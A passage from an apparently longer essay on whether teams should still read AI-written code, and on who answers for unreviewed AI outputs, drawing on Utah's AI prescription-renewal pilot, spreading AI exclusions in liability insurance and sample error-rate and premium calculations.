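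His example is a service that reports live American football scores. He would check that the scores match the games and that replies arrive within 200 milliseconds. He would also ask his agent to write tests for whether passwords had leaked into the logs, and would have software check those tests instead of reading them himself. His method works well for the scores, because a wrong one is easy to see and correct. It is riskier for the passwords, because he could use the product for months without noticing a leak.

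In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Rachel Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, thinks that teams use code review for too many purposes. Laycock is responding to Brian Houck, who defends review partly because it spreads knowledge and teaches junior engineers. Laycock values both, but asks why teams wait until the code is finished. They could compare designs before building one, and junior engineers could learn more by working beside experienced colleagues than by reading their finished code. Software can check formatting and known security problems.

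She would keep human review for exceptions, such as major changes to a system's structure, sensitive security code and anything the team feels unsure about. She also opposes having an AI imitate the human reviewer, because that speeds up the old procedure without anyone asking what it is for.

By contrast, *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now". Like Karpathy, Osmani points out that agents write code much faster than people can check it. He cites industry data in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI, and argues that reviewers couldn't keep up. He notes that the company behind the data sells products in this market. He also uses AI to sort incoming changes to his own projects.

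He recommends more review when a failure would do more damage, when the code will last longer and when more people need to understand it. A person building a prototype with no users can rely mostly on tests, but a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system can't.

Laycock and Osmani therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both want experienced people to examine risky changes, and neither wants every change reviewed equally closely. They differ more over how to handle ordinary changes. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, proposes a practical compromise. Whoever submits a change must understand and test it, then ask colleagues specific questions about the parts that matter. If there are no such questions, the team can merge the change without further review, as long as its members trust each other and its automated checks are good enough.

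Review by exception works only if the team can tell which changes are risky. Suppose a team reads only the tenth of changes it considers riskiest, and that tenth includes 60% of the changes that cause serious failures. Tests or monitoring then have to catch the other 40%. That may be acceptable for a photo-sharing feature, but probably not for code that controls access to a bank. Both sides argue mainly from experience and industry statistics, so a team that wants to stop reading code would do well to try it first on projects where it can easily reverse a mistake.

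### Who is responsible for an unread output

Even if a model is very reliable, someone still has to decide who should pay when it fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules overturn the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't prepared for this. When people review code, at least one person other than the author has judged each change acceptable.

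Utah's rules assign responsibility separately from checking. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every AI renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. Companies must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims. They can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and patients keep their right to sue.

But the doctor named on a renewal may not have read the request, because in later phases of the Doctronic pilot, renewals can reach a pharmacy before any doctor sees them. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor's only role was to be the named prescriber. This is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

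IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, and that one of its founders has said the company will take the risk. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't decided whether to hold the company responsible as they would a doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the medical board to preserve doctors' oversight.

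Other companies may have less insurance than they think. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it.

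Insurers also have little loss history to work from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. These companies may have had few losses so far, or their errors may not have come to light yet.

Some insurance includes monitoring, so the client pays someone else to do some of the checking. A start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor all of a client's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

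An insurer needs to know the error rate even if it checks no outputs itself. Suppose a firm produces 100,000 outputs a year and each error leads to a $5,000 claim. If the firm has checked 3,000 outputs and found no errors, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 100 claims and $500,000 a year. If it has checked 30,000 and found none, the upper limit falls to ten claims and $50,000 a year. An insurer that charged for the highest plausible rate could then lower the annual premium by $450,000. The extra 27,000 checks would cost $540,000 at $20 each, so the savings would cover them in about 14 months if the firm kept the same model.

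An insurer could reduce this cost by combining records from many clients that use the same model for the same task. If 100 firms each checked 300 outputs and found no errors, their combined records would provide the 30,000 checks needed to support an error rate below one in 10,000. House insurance works partly because most fires are unrelated. But these firms would share the model's faults, so one bad update could produce claims from all 100 in the same week. The insurer would have to hold enough money to pay them all at once, or exclude the risk.
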